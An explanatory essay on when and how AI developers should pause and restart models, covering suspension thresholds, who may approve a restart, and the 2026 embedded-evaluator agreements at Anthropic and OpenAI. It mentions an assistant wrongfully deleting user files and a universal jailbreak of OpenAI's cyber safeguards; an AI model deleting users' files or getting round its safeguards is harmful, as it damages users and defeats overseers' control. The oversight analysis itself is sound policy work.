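After restoring staff access to its long-horizon model, OpenAI concluded that developers need to be able to pause a system or return to an earlier version when necessary. Developers must also be willing to do so, even soon after assuring everyone that the system was ready.

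Rules written before the restart make this easier, provided they allow for bad luck. Suppose the company would accept one wrongful deletion in a million sessions. Over the 300,000 sessions of stage 3, an assistant that just meets this standard has a 26% chance of at least one wrongful deletion (1 − e^(−0.3)), so suspending it after any deletion would take about one such assistant in four offline again. The chance of two or more is less than 4%, whereas an assistant that fails once in 30,000 sessions would almost certainly produce at least two. The company could therefore delay the next stage after one deletion, and suspend the assistant for everyone after two in the same 300,000 sessions. It should suspend the assistant immediately if the recovery system cannot reverse a deletion.

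The rule also has to specify who can pause and resume a system. In the September incident that followed OpenAI's August restart, staff were unsure whether to stop the run. An engineer on duty should be able to pause a system without asking anyone, but ending the pause should require a reviewer's approval. This makes a mistaken pause easy to start, so the company should promise to review each pause quickly and should not punish an engineer who paused in good faith.

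A renewed pause is easier for customers if they have a fallback, so a developer can keep an older model running and tell customers beforehand which events would move them back to it. By contrast, in its letter restoring Anthropic's models, the US government reserved the right to reimpose controls but did not promise notice.

A rule for pausing again helps only if people can respond before the harm is complete. It is therefore a strong reason to accept a slightly earlier restart for an assistant that deletes recoverable files, but a weak one for a model that could do irreversible damage within hours.

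### Who should approve the restart?

| | Access | Independence from the developer | Speed | Can it refuse a restart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal committee | Potentially complete | Low | Hours to days | Sometimes, but executives may overrule it |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the developer grants | Moderate; the developer usually chooses it | Days to months, faster if it already works there | Not under current agreements |
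| Auditor | Whatever its contract provides | Depends on who pays and on other business | Weeks to months | Only if a contract or law makes its approval necessary |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | High, though open to political pressure | Hours to months | Yes, where it has legal power |

An internal committee knows the system best and works fastest, but its members work for the company that loses money during the pause. OpenAI's board has a legal duty that partly addresses this conflict of interest. Not For Private Gain reports that when California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure, they required its directors to consider only its mission of benefiting humanity when making safety and security decisions. A director who approved a restart to protect revenue would breach that duty, but the breach would be hard to prove because the director could sincerely say that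 the evidence looked good enough.

Outside evaluators are less exposed to the company's finances, but they depend on it for access and time. This dependence mattered in the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's cyber safeguards in only six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it fixed the problem and that other outside testers confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version. The testers who found the jailbreak therefore could not say whether the fix worked. A good condition for lifting a pause would be that whoever found a fault retests the fix, as long as the developer has to give them enough time.

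The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in was also short of time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit initially had two days at OpenAI's offices, and later visits brought the total to six days. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Such an inquiry can expose serious faults, but it is a weak basis for declaring a system safe.

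More time would not solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results are very informative about behaviour outside the settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). An outside evaluator can offer a second judgement of the evidence, and often better evidence, but therefore cannot guarantee that a restart is safe.

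An auditor checks a company's claims against a standard, which is difficult when developers have not published the results they require before resuming.

Regulators can make a company wait before resuming deployment, as aviation and nuclear regulators do, but they may need outside help to understand a repair to an AI system. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) also reports that President Trump has signalled he intends to leave the companies to police themselves.

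A workable arrangement would probably combine these bodies. Evaluators who already know the developer's systems could have the power to delay any restart for, say, two weeks, and would have to publish their reasons. A regulator could then extend the delay or let it lapse. This would avoid giving a small nonprofit an unlimited veto, and the developer would know the longest it could wait without hearing from a public authority. In the United States, this arrangement would need either a new law or a contract that the developer could not simply cancel during a pause.

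### What came of the September pledges?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators were to have access comparable to an employee's, which would address the problem of speed because they would understand a system before anyone had to pause it.

Anthropic named its first partner six days later. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic is paying Accenture directly but thinks governments or a shared fund should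 eventually fund the work.

That day, more than 100 researchers published a letter saying that, to be independent, such an evaluator should not belong to an AI developer, have other significant business with it, or accept payment that depends on the evaluator's findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025.

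METR is a better fit. It takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. Reuters reported on 15 October that six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk assessors (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's findings but cannot veto publication, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction.

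In Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for an authority that can give a bank orders, while Anthropic can choose a different evaluator.

In METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would have helped other developers go faster. He also said that the project began well before the pledge and was separate from it, so the new terms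 may work better. If a report on a restart were redacted in a similar way, the public would have to take METR's verdict largely on trust.

OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is correct, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less.

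The agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo Research's four-month assessment is the most substantial. METR will examine one large training run instead of conducting the broader survey it had proposed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, with a longer assessment planned for early 2027. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi pointed out that the evaluators have no access to the company's internal messages, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Anyone reviewing a decision to resume would need to check whether OpenAI had kept those commitments.

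Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, so readers would at least know that information is missing.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that an evaluator must agree before a paused system returns. If Anthropic restarted too early, METR could say so publicly. Transluce could not do the same for a model that only OpenAI's staff use, because its agreement does not let it share results about such models with the public.
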